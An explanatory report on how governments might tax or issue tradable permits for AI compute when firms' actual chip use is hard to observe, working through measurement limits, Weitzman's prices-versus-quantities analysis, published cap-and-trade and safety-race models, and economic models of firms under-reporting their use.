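# Taxing and Permitting AI Compute When Actual Use Is Hidden

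## What does it mean to limit compute use that a regulator cannot see?

Compute is the arithmetic that computer chips perform to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government that wanted to reduce compute use, or collect a share of the money it brings in, could tax each unit or issue a fixed number of permits that companies could trade. Governments already tax petrol by the litre and require power stations to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Both quantities can be measured, because pumps meter the petrol and the fuel a station burns determines its emissions fairly closely. Regulators have no similar meter for compute. They can count chips, find the buildings that house them and look up how much electricity they draw, but information about how hard the chips worked, and on what, is mostly in the records of the firms that would have to pay.

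### Chips, training and inference

Compute is measured in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI developers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, named after the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for computer graphics. Nvidia's H100, which researchers commonly use as a reference point, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, or nearly 10^15.

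Developers train a model by feeding it huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model. Each use of the finished model, such as planning a trip or writing a program, is called inference. One inference uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but there are so many that together they use more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that inference accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the total, though those estimates date from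 2021 or earlier.

Governments care about this count because it partly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly as developers train it with more compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute therefore tracks risk as well, because a more capable model can do more damage if misused and more people will rely on it. They also favour training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are easier to control than published data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold from others.

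Training compute is a rough proxy, and it is getting rougher. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and some small, specialised models may pose serious risks. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Reasoning systems also gain ability by using more compute when they answer, working through many intermediate steps first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to this and to post-training. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that requires 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts at each question.

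That example bears on what a government should count, though it is not a measurement. Existing legal thresholds apply only to training, whereas a tax or permit on all compute would also cover inference. The drawback is that an operation that helps a pupil with homework would count as much as one that helps to design a weapon.

### Stock and flow

A limit on compute can attach to either of two quantities. The stock is the chips that a firm or a country has at a given date. The flow is the operations that those chips perform over a period. A warehouse of idle chips is a large stock with no flow at all. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula that connects them:

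operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. At 100 percent utilisation, the formula gives capacity, which is the most computation the chips could do in the given time.

Take a fleet of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, so roughly 100,000 H100s. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, and the fleet's capacity over that time is

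100,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 = 8.64 × 10^26 operations.

No real fleet reaches its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Training runs for language models typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of peak. At 40 percent, the fleet performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If its owner reports 30 percent, declared use is about 2.6 × 10^26. The remaining 8.6 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the total, are hidden use, the gap between what a firm performs and what it declares. This hidden use is almost as large as a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that no model in the records of the research group Epoch AI had passed before xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

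An official who knew everything about the fleet except its utilisation would have no reason to query the false figure, because 30 percent is well inside the normal range. Even honest reports can be imprecise. The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. That tolerance does little harm when the purpose is to sort models whose training compute differs by factors of ten. But if a tax allowed the same margin, the fleet's owner could declare 2.66 × 10^26 operations and omit about 8 × 10^25 without exceeding it.

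Utilisation is the least certain term in the formula, but peak speed is somewhat uncertain too. A chip typically performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts an operation the same at either precision. A regulator who wrongly assumed 16-bit work would therefore estimate a fleet's capacity at half its true level. Specialists' estimates can also be inconsistent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s working for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, but with the Commission's peak speed for the H100, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26.

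### What a regulator can see

Large fleets are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. On the same basis, the 100,000-chip fleet would draw nearly 130. Sites of this size need permits and a high-capacity power connection, and most would be easy to find on satellite images, although an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant. But a regulator who finds the building still does not know which models run there or how much of the computing is related to AI.

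The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent most of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A register of chip owners would therefore often identify the cloud company instead of the developer. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers their compute from power capacity and spending, and gives wide ranges for many of its estimates. Google DeepMind is among the hardest cases, since much of Google's hardware goes to outside customers or to other parts of the company. These estimates cover the capacity available to each developer, but not how many operations it performs.

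| Access | Evidence | What a regulator can learn from it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually visible | Chip sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Who uses them, and how hard |
| Usually visible | Buildings | Where large clusters stand | Which models run there |
| Usually visible | Power supply | Roughly how large and how active a site is | Exact operations, and their purpose |
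| Only from others | Cloud bills | Which customer had which chips, for how many hours | How busy the chips were |
| Only from others | Machine logs | Utilisation, and traffic between chips | The customer's code and data |
| Known to the firm alone | Purpose of the work | Whether a job was training, research or customer service | Everything, unless the firm tells the truth |
| Known to the firm alone | Links between jobs | Which operations went into one model | Everything, unless the firm tells the truth |

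Cloud bills are the most robust of the records that others hold. Heim and colleagues judge it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the record of what hardware it rented and for how long. But a bill measures only access to that hardware. They distinguish a theoretical compute budget, which multiplies the rented chips by their hours and an assumed speed, from an empirical one, which rests on readings from the machines. Only readings can show whether rented chips sat idle. Cloud companies already collect many of them to keep their equipment running well, and a customer that disguised its work would probably lose some performance. When a developer owns its data centre, however, the bills and logs come from the same firm that owes the tax.

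A firm's private knowledge matters most when a rule applies to a single model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates private synthetic data to train a model must count the compute used to generate it, including compute for samples it discarded. It need not count compute used for exploratory research or for testing the model's abilities. Two jobs may look identical to an outsider even though only one of them counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders also know very little about AI systems that companies use only internally. Companies don't sell the inference these systems perform, so there are no customer invoices to inspect.

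### Tax, permit, licence and cap

A compute tax is a charge on each unit of compute that a firm declares or auditors find. The government sets the price, and firms decide how much to use at that price.

A tradable permit is a right to use one unit of compute in a given period, and its holder may sell it at the market price. The government fixes the total by choosing how many permits to issue, and trading sets the price.

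A licence is permission to own or run AI chips. A government grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. The licence sets who may use compute and on what terms, but it need not specify how much they may use.

A training-run cap is a legal limit on the number of operations used to train one model. A firm can comply with the cap on every model and still train as many models, and serve as many customers, as its chips allow.

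The instruments require different information. To collect a tax or check permits, a regulator needs to know a firm's total operations, whatever their purpose. To enforce a training-run cap, it needs to know which operations belong to the same run, and a developer can split a run across several cloud companies so that each part looks small. Licences depend less on measurement, but Sastry and colleagues report worries that licensing large-scale compute would raise barriers to competition, concentrate power and let industry capture its regulator.

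### Why limit compute at all?

People propose compute limits for different reasons, one of which is safety. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a certain size and track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for the same purpose. Both proposals are meant to prevent a very large run from producing a catastrophically dangerous model, so average use across the industry is not their concern. The regime in *The Closing Window* would leave inference on existing models unrestricted.

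If the concern is energy, the total number of operations matters, and no official has to work out which jobs belong to which model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in limits on AI operations, meant to reward efficiency and make AI more sustainable and more widely accessible. However, operations only approximate electricity use, because newer chips do more operations with the same power.

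A finance ministry would tax compute to raise revenue, but the number of operations may be a poor tax base. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (the fragment of text in which language models read and write), points out that a firm might learn to produce the same output with half the operations. Its compute tax would then halve, even though its product displaced as much economic value as before. Some schemes combine raising revenue with limiting compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a citizens' dividend. This charge is harder to evade because it applies to the stock of compute and robots, and the state collects it before anyone builds them.

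Some people want no limit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* includes the argument against its own proposal: oversight could slow economic growth, and a country that restricts large-scale computing might fall behind in a technology that matters for its security.

These purposes call for different designs. A finance ministry wants a tax base that stays broad, while a safety regulator might count a shrinking one as success. A safety regulator can also tolerate less concealment. If the treasury missed the 8.6 × 10^25 operations that the fleet's owner left out, it would lose a quarter of the tax due, which is serious but limited, and a meter would still record the electricity they used. For a safety regulator, those operations could be the very training run that the scheme was meant to prevent.

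## How would a compute tax or permit market work if use could be measured?

Suppose every AI chip had an accurate meter and every firm reported the readings. Economists have studied taxes and permits for decades assuming similarly accurate measurement, mostly as ways to reduce pollution, and proposals for pricing compute borrow heavily from their work.

### A tax and a permit market with a perfect meter

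Pollution is the standard example of an externality, a harm to people other than those who cause it. A factory pays for its coal but not for the damage its smoke does to its neighbours' lungs, so it burns more coal than it would if it paid for both. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging the polluter for the damage. A Pigouvian tax on compute would equal the harm that one more unit does to everyone else, for example through higher electricity bills near a data centre or a greater risk of a dangerous model.

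Suppose firms A and B each use five units of compute a year, where a unit is 10^26 operations. After chip and electricity costs, A's units are worth $90 million, $70 million, $50 million, $40 million and $30 million. B's less profitable units are worth $25 million, $20 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million. If the government sets a tax of $22 million a unit, each firm keeps only the units worth more than the tax, so A keeps all five and B keeps one. The tax eliminates the four least valuable units without officials having to find out which they are.

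The government could instead issue six permits, three to each firm, and let the firms trade. A would pay up to $40 million for a fourth permit and $30 million for a fifth. B would sell its third permit for anything over $15 million and its second for anything over $20 million. A therefore buys two permits from B, at a price between $20 million and $25 million, and both firms use the same amounts as under the tax. Limiting each firm to three units would also cut the total to six, but at a higher cost, because A would have to give up valuable work while B carried on with less valuable work.

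| Rule | A uses | B uses | Value of the compute given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 units | 5 units | None |
| Tax of $22 million a unit | 5 units | 1 unit | $50 million |
| Six tradable permits | 5 units | 1 unit | $50 million |
| Limit of three units per firm | 3 units | 3 units | $85 million |

Montero (2004), in *Markets for Environmental Protection*, gives the general version for a whole industry. His regulator does not know what any one firm would lose by cutting back, but knows how those losses are distributed across the industry. The regulator can therefore calculate which tax would produce a given industry total, or what price a given number of permits would fetch. For every tax, there is a number of permits whose market price equals the tax. The economist John Dales suggested tradable pollution permits in 1968, and David Montgomery proved the equivalence in 1972 for a competitive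 market, where no single firm can move the price.

### Choosing when costs are uncertain

A tax and permits no longer give the same result if the regulator is wrong about what compute is worth. If a popular new product made every unit in the example worth $20 million more than the government expected, even B's least valuable unit would be worth $25 million, so the $22 million tax would not reduce use at all. Six permits would still hold use at six units, but the price of each would rise to between $40 million and $45 million. A regulator can therefore fix the price with a tax or the quantity with permits, but the other remains uncertain.

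Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these errors is likely to cost society more. His formula, with the curves approximated by straight lines, is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Δ (delta) is the expected gain to society from using a tax instead of permits. If it is negative, permits are better. The other symbols describe what happens as firms cut their compute use unit by unit:

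- C″ is the rate at which the cost of cutting one more unit rises. It is positive, because firms give up their least valuable work first.
- B″ is the rate at which the benefit of cutting one more unit changes. It is zero or negative, because the first cuts remove the worst of the harm.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of cutting, a measure of how wrong the regulator is likely to be.

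Since σ² and C″² are always positive, the sign of Δ depends only on which slope is steeper. Greater uncertainty makes the gap between the two policies larger but doesn't change which is better. Suppose each further unit cut costs firms $2 million more than the last (C″ = 2), and the regulator's estimate of the cost is equally likely to be $6 million too high or too low (σ² = 36). If the benefit of cutting falls by only $1 million a unit (B″ = −1), then Δ = 36 × 1 / 8 = 4.5, and the tax is better by $4.5 million on average. If the benefit falls by $8 million a unit (B″ = −8), then Δ = 36 × (−6) / 8 = −27, and permits are better by $27 million on average.

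Weitzman illustrates the case for fixed quantities with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes would be inefficient, since some could do it far more cheaply than others. But offering a price for planes would be worse, because airlines might supply too few and people would die.

Whether a tax or permits would work better for compute depends on the kind of harm. For electricity use, each additional megawatt-hour usually does about as much harm as the one before it, at least until a local grid nears its limit, so B″ is close to zero and a tax is better. If AI became much more dangerous once total use passed some level, B″ would be steep around that level and permits would be better. The formula uses a straight line, which is a poor approximation of a sudden jump in harm, so here it can indicate which instrument is better but not reliably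 by how much. Permits would also help only if the danger depended on total use. If it depended on the size of one training run, a single buyer could use all the permits for that run.

The best-known application of the formula is to climate change, where it favours a tax. According to Weitzman (2018), *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, this is because carbon dioxide does its damage by accumulating. The emissions of any five or ten years are a tiny part of the stock already in the air, so the benefit of cutting one more tonne hardly changes over such a period. Knowledge gained from past AI experiments also accumulates, but recent compute use is a much larger share of the total. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the cumulative compute used for frontier models is doubling every six months. At that rate, the past year accounts for three-quarters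 of all the compute ever used for them. The argument for a carbon tax therefore does not apply to AI compute, even if the harm comes from the accumulated total.

Another difference from carbon strengthens the case for permits. Uncertainty about the harm normally doesn't affect Weitzman's comparison of taxes and permits, because it hurts both equally. Montero notes an exception when the costs and benefits of cutting tend to rise together, which favours permits. That seems likely for compute, because a better algorithm would make each operation more valuable to the firm and could also make it more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, firms would respond by using more compute just when cutting back would bring the most benefit.

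Governments could combine a tax with permits. Economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that permits with a price ceiling and floor do better on average than either a tax or permits alone. If the permit price reaches the ceiling, the government sells extra permits at that price; if it falls to the floor, the government pays firms for further cuts. This would suit a scheme meant to save energy, but in one meant to prevent a catastrophe, the extra permits would raise the cap on compute just when demand was highest.

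Several countries might regulate compute at once, each taking the others' policies into account. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each country should still compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits, as long as uncertainties are independent across countries. They probably aren't independent for AI, since a new algorithm can change the value of compute everywhere within weeks.

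Administrative and political considerations may matter as much as the slopes. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that firms already know how to file taxes and governments already know how to collect and audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen think taxes are poorly suited to some harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The American measures they describe would mostly tax electricity or company shares, or collect contributions from technology firms, and none sets a rate per operation. Weitzman also warns in a footnote to his 1974 paper that a price may be a poor choice if an activity is hard to measure continuously but easy to check against a standard.

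### A permit market for inference

The most detailed design for a permit market in AI operations is *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi. It covers only inference for customers, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI compute would damage research, and they see inference as the main source of both revenue and emissions. A government body would give allowances each year to every company above a certain size. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding the allowances they hold.

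Their mathematical model begins with a company that chooses how many operations, x, to perform. More operations improve its AI's performance but cost money. Without any scheme, the company chooses x to make its utility as high as possible:

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

The term x^(−k) stands for the AI's errors, which shrink as x grows, and k determines how fast they shrink. The cost of each operation is a. The company stops adding operations when the improvement from one more is just worth its cost. This gives the paper's first theorem:

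x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits, the company may also sell y operations' worth of allowances at a price b, or buy them, in which case y is negative. Its utility becomes −x^(−k) − ax + by, and the operations it uses and sells cannot add up to more than its allocation, F. An operation now costs the company b as well as a, because it could have sold the allowance instead of using it. The second theorem follows:

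x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)), and y* = F − x*

If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, in arbitrary units, the company uses √(1/0.01) = 10 units of compute without permits and √(1/0.02), or about 7.1, with them, a fall of 29 percent. The size of its permit allocation determines whether it buys or sells permits, but not how much compute it uses. A tax of 0.01 per unit would reduce use by the same amount.

The proof is correct, but it assumes much of what a real scheme would have to achieve. It takes the permit price b as given. If every company were like this one and received allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell 2.9 and none would want to buy. The price would drop to zero and use would go back to 10. To keep the price at 0.01, the government would have to limit allowances to about 7.1 units per company. The model also rules out cheating, since the company cannot use more than its allowances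 permit, and the equations do not include the penalties described in the paper.

The paper reports that the scheme can leave companies better off. In the example, any company allocated more than about 8.3 units gains. But companies buy allowances from each other, so the payments cancel out across the industry, and each company has moved away from the amount of compute that suited it best. The industry as a whole must therefore lose, even if some companies gain, and the case for the scheme has to rest on its benefits to everyone else.

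A more basic problem is that the allocation rule does not fix the total number of allowances. Each company's allowances would equal its output (the number of operations it performs) multiplied by an efficiency benchmark (the power needed per operation) and an assistance factor. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise it for clean energy or lower it as a punishment. A company that doubles its operations would therefore receive about twice as many allowances, perhaps after a lag. That weakens the incentive to cut back, because using less this year means receiving fewer allowances later. The paper distinguishes cap-and-trade from credit programmes, which reward efficiency but let total emissions grow, and its design is closer to a credit programme.

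The allowances are also for power rather than operations, so a company that halved the power it needs per operation could perform twice as many operations with the same allowances. This is reasonable for saving energy, but it makes the scheme unsuitable as a limit on compute.

### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

A tax and a permit market both raise the price of compute, and developers might respond by spending less on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this possibility. In the model, developers racing to build a new AI system each buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Any developer can cause a disaster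 in the main version of the model, though the paper also considers a version where only the winner can.

Two equations describe what the compute buys:

performance = constant × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = constant × (compute spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

A safety score is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a score of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

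When the developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a tax makes each developer halve both kinds of spending. This multiplies the safety score by (1/2)^(α − θβ). With θ = 2, a score of 4 rises to about 5.7, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent, because each developer does less safety work but its weaker system needs much less. With θ = 0.5, the score falls to about 3.4 and the chance to 77 percent, because the weaker system is only slightly easier to make safe, which doesn't make up for the lost safety work.

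Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a government that taxed compute to improve safety could not be sure that the tax would do so. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably more likely, but they also give examples in which the two go together. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed often, so a compute tax in that market would reduce both performance and safety. They also cite a 2022 study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew.

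The model gives less intuitive results when developers face different prices. If one developer's compute becomes cheap enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can put most of its effort into safety. A small discount can reduce safety, because rivals may cut corners to keep up. Even a discount for a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. A tax with exemptions for favoured firms would carry this risk. Free permits would not, provided the firm could sell them and the number it received did not depend on its use, because the firm would still give up the market price of every permit it used.

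These findings come from a computer search over many combinations of values, not a mathematical proof. The model also leaves out some likely effects of a tax, because it assumes that developers cannot quit the race when compute becomes too expensive and that the prize is the same however good the winning system is. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He considers payments that depend on behaviour, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, more promising.

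### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposed a similar idea in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published through the World Economic Forum in February 2026. A regulator would use compute and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. The number of permits a run needed would depend on a risk multiplier, which independent evaluators would help set. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute.

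Christoph gives no figures, but in a hypothetical case where permits cost $50 million a unit, a three-unit run with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 4.5 permits, costing $225 million. If better safeguards cut the multiplier to 0.8, the developer would need 2.4 permits, costing $120 million, so it would gain from any safety work that achieved this for less than $105 million. Unlike a plain tax, the scheme rewards safety directly and does not depend on the unknown θ.

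Lowering the multiplier also loosens the cap. Sixty permits would allow 40 units of training at a multiplier of 1.5, but 75 units at 0.8. That is harmless if the lower score reflects a real fall in risk. If developers learn to please the evaluators without becoming safer, the scheme allows nearly twice as much dangerous training. Christoph compares his multipliers to the risk weights that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and acknowledges that banking regulators also face gaming.

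He would enforce the system with random audits and penalties that rise with repeated offences, meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion. He is optimistic about measurement because cloud companies already track use to the GPU-hour, although a GPU-hour measures access to a chip, not the work it did. He expects it to be harder to decide which runs are high-stakes and to stop developers from splitting a run into pieces below the threshold. He also worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research. The EU's carbon market, his main precedent, began badly because regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent since 2005.

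Bornstein and Bedi would exempt training, and Christoph would exempt inference. Under either plan, developers would have a reason to shift effort to the exempt activity, and reasoning systems let them do so because extra inference compute can replace some training. A scheme covering both would have to decide whether a firm may use an inference permit for training. In Montero's analysis of markets for two pollutants, a regulator with perfect measurement and enforcement should allow exchange between the markets when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, which is also the condition that favors a tax. When the benefit curve is steeper, the regulator should keep the markets separate. By that rule, a regulator that feared a sharp rise in danger from training would keep training permits separate.

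### Free permits or an auction?

In a competitive market, the way the government distributes permits does not affect their price or how much compute each firm uses, because a firm that got a permit free still gives up the market price when it uses the permit instead of selling it. The method of distribution does affect who gets the money. In the example of firms A and B, six permits at $22 million each are worth $132 million. The government would collect that amount if it auctioned the permits, as it would with the tax, but the firms would keep it if they got the permits free.

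The simplest way to give permits away is to allocate them in proportion to past use, which is known as grandfathering. This favours established firms, because a start-up with no history gets nothing. It also gives firms that expect the scheme a reason to use more compute before it begins. An auction treats old and new firms alike and raises revenue. Christoph would spend some of that revenue on audits and safety testing in countries that lack them. Faivre and Cen likewise count paying for AI oversight among the main reasons to tax AI, since many existing plans for oversight have no secure funding.

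Bornstein and Bedi prefer free permits because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. The European Union, China, California and South Korea give away carbon permits partly because they have the same fear about heavy industry. But free permits keep a company in the country only if it would lose them by leaving. A company that could keep its grandfathered permits might move its data centres abroad and sell the permits. Tying permits to current output at home would prevent this, but it would also let the total number of permits grow, so free permits will not easily give a government both a firm cap and strong protection against relocation.

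An international scheme would have to divide permits between countries before any firm received one. Plan A, the production cap in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would face this problem. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, predicts that dividing the robot permits would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China would lose some of its lead under a per-person limit, while the United States would object to dividing permits by how many robots each country already had. The positions would probably be reversed for compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so a division based on existing compute would favor the United States.

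### Saving permits for later

Carbon markets usually let firms bank unused permits, or save them for a later year. Banking smooths the price, because firms save permits when they are cheap and use them when they are expensive. Bornstein and Bedi include banking in their design but leave it out of their equations, which cover a single year.

Economists disagree about the value of letting firms move permits between years. In Weitzman's 2018 model, firms can bank permits and borrow them from future years, and they know their future costs before the regulator does. Even so, the better of a fixed tax and a fixed yearly quantity always outperforms this flexible system on average. Pizer and Prest reach a more favourable result in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, where the government revises the number of permits as it learns. Firms then trade in expectation of the next revision,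 and under some assumptions the outcome is the best possible in every period. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports banking for pollutants whose harm accumulates, because the year of an emission then makes little difference.

The year in which a compute permit is used matters a great deal because algorithms improve. A permit for 10^26 operations would let a developer train a more capable model in three years than it could today. Developers would therefore have good reason to hoard permits, and several years' worth could be used at once, even if the government had issued a safe number each year. This may be tolerable if the purpose is to save energy, but a safety regulator would do better to let permits expire at the end of each period or to reduce their value with age.

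### A market with few buyers

The proof that taxes and permits are equivalent assumes a competitive market, but the one for AI compute is far from competitive. A handful of companies own most of the hardware, and Bornstein and Bedi themselves describe frontier AI as an oligopoly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that this is likely to last because training a frontier model is extremely expensive and a successful model can spread almost instantly to any available hardware. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026.

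A large firm could use a permit market against its rivals. In the example, A needs five of the six permits and B needs one. If A bought the sixth permit and left it unused, B would have to shut down. A would have to offer slightly more than the $25 million B would pay to stay in business, but that could be a bargain for A if the two firms were competing for the same customers. A could not do this under a tax, because B could always pay $22 million and keep operating. A large buyer can also do milder damage by buying fewer permits to keep the price low, which reduces the income of small firms that hoped to sell theirs.

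Regulators could limit how many permits one firm may hold or make unused permits expire. Bornstein and Bedi would let the government reduce the allocation of a company that behaved like a monopolist. A price ceiling would also protect small firms, since they could always buy permits from the government at that price. Each extra permit sold would, however, raise the total amount of compute allowed.

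Breaking up a dominant position might not make AI safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer far ahead of its rivals has less need to cut corners, and safety can be especially poor when one developer has only a slight lead. A permit market that small firms could enter easily would be fairer and probably lead to more innovation, but it could produce a close race in which developers neglect safety.

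## What changes when firms can under-report their use?

When firms report their own compute use instead of having it metered, each firm chooses both how much to use and how much to report, and it pays only on the amount it reports. Economists have studied this pair of choices since the 1970s, mostly for factories that report their own pollution. In the standard model, cheating under a tax mainly reduces government revenue, while cheating under a permit scheme lets total use exceed the cap. Both results depend on how the fine grows with the offence and on how the regulator chooses whom to audit.

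### A tax on declared use

Call actual use q, declared use r and hidden use v, so that v = q − r. The firm pays a tax t on every unit it declares. With probability p, the regulator discovers the hidden use and fines the firm. The firm chooses q and r to make this sum as large as possible:

value of q − t × r − p × fine on v

Suppose a firm using q units of compute values one more unit at 100 − q dollars, so the first unit is worth about $100 and the seventieth about $30. Suppose also that a firm caught hiding v units pays a fine of 5v² dollars, so hiding one more unit adds about 10v dollars to the fine. The fine is $500 for hiding 10 units and $2,000 for hiding 20. With a tax of $30 a unit, an honest firm uses 70 units.

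Now let the detection probability be 0.2. Hiding one more unit adds 0.2 × 10v, or 2v dollars, to the firm's expected fine. That is less than the tax until v reaches 15, so the firm hides 15 units. It would lose money by hiding more, so it declares the rest and pays $30 for each. Its last unit therefore costs the same as an honest firm's, so it also uses 70 units, of which it declares 55. If the regulator halves its auditing, so that p = 0.1, the firm hides 30 units and declares 40, but it still uses 70.

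The best choice of q requires 100 − q = p × 10v, and the best choice of r requires t = p × 10v. Together these give 100 − q = t, so q does not depend on the detection probability. Harford (1978) derived this result for a pollution tax. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, extended the analysis to permits and to cautious firms. A cautious firm hides less than one that is indifferent to risk, but it uses the same amount of compute.

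Weak auditing reduces revenue. An honest firm pays $2,100 in tax. At a detection probability of p = 0.2, the firm pays $1,650 in tax and an average of $225 in fines, and at p = 0.1 it pays $1,200 and $450. The firm hides more as audits become rarer, until at about p = 0.043 it hides all 70 units. Below that point the firm pays no tax, so the tax no longer affects its decisions. Only the expected fine limits use, so weaker audits now raise it. At p = 0.02 the firm uses about 83 units, and with no audits it uses 100.

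A government that taxes compute to save electricity could tolerate a good deal of under-reporting, since a firm that under-reports uses no more electricity than an honest one. That would not reassure a safety regulator, who needs to know what the unreported compute is used for.

The result also depends on how firms are chosen for audit. It holds if audits are random, or if the chance of an audit depends only on the gap between actual and declared use. Otherwise, as Malik shows, the firm's last unit costs it the tax plus an extra term. For a firm indifferent to risk, that term is the fine multiplied by the change in audit probability when actual and declared use both rise by one unit.

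A compute regulator would probably choose which firms to audit by looking at power consumption, which rises with actual use. Suppose that at p = 0.2 each further unit of use adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of an audit. The firm hiding 15 units faces a fine of $1,125, so its last unit costs about $31 instead of $30, and it uses slightly less than an honest firm. Audits aimed at suspiciously low declarations have the opposite effect. Each declared unit then lowers the firm's chance of an audit, which offsets part of the tax, so the firm uses more than an honest one would.

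### The same firm under a permit scheme

Suppose the government instead issues permits for 70 units per firm to a group of identical firms. If the firms report honestly, the permit price is $30. If p = 0.2 and the price is still $30, each firm prefers to hide 15 units and buy only 55 permits. This leaves 15 permits per firm without a buyer, so the price falls. The lower price makes buying permits more attractive compared with hiding, and makes compute cheaper to use. The price settles at $20, where each firm hides 10 units, holds 70 permits and uses 80 units.

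A firm chooses its compute use q so that 100 − q equals the permit price P, and hides an amount v so that 10pv also equals P. Since q = 70 + v, hidden use is v = 30 / (1 + 10p). If p = 0.1, then v = 15, q = 85 and the permit price is $15.

| Detection probability | Tax of $30: actual use | Tax of $30: declared use | Permits for 70: actual use | Permits for 70: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest firms | 70 | 70 | 70 | $30 |
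| 0.2 | 70 | 55 | 80 | $20 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 40 | 85 | $15 |
| 0.02 | 83.3 | 0 | 95 | $5 |

Firms still use every permit, so each hidden unit is a unit above the cap. If the government auctions the permits, its revenue also falls. At p = 0.2 it collects $1,400 from each firm, less than the $1,650 it would collect from a tax that firms partly evade.

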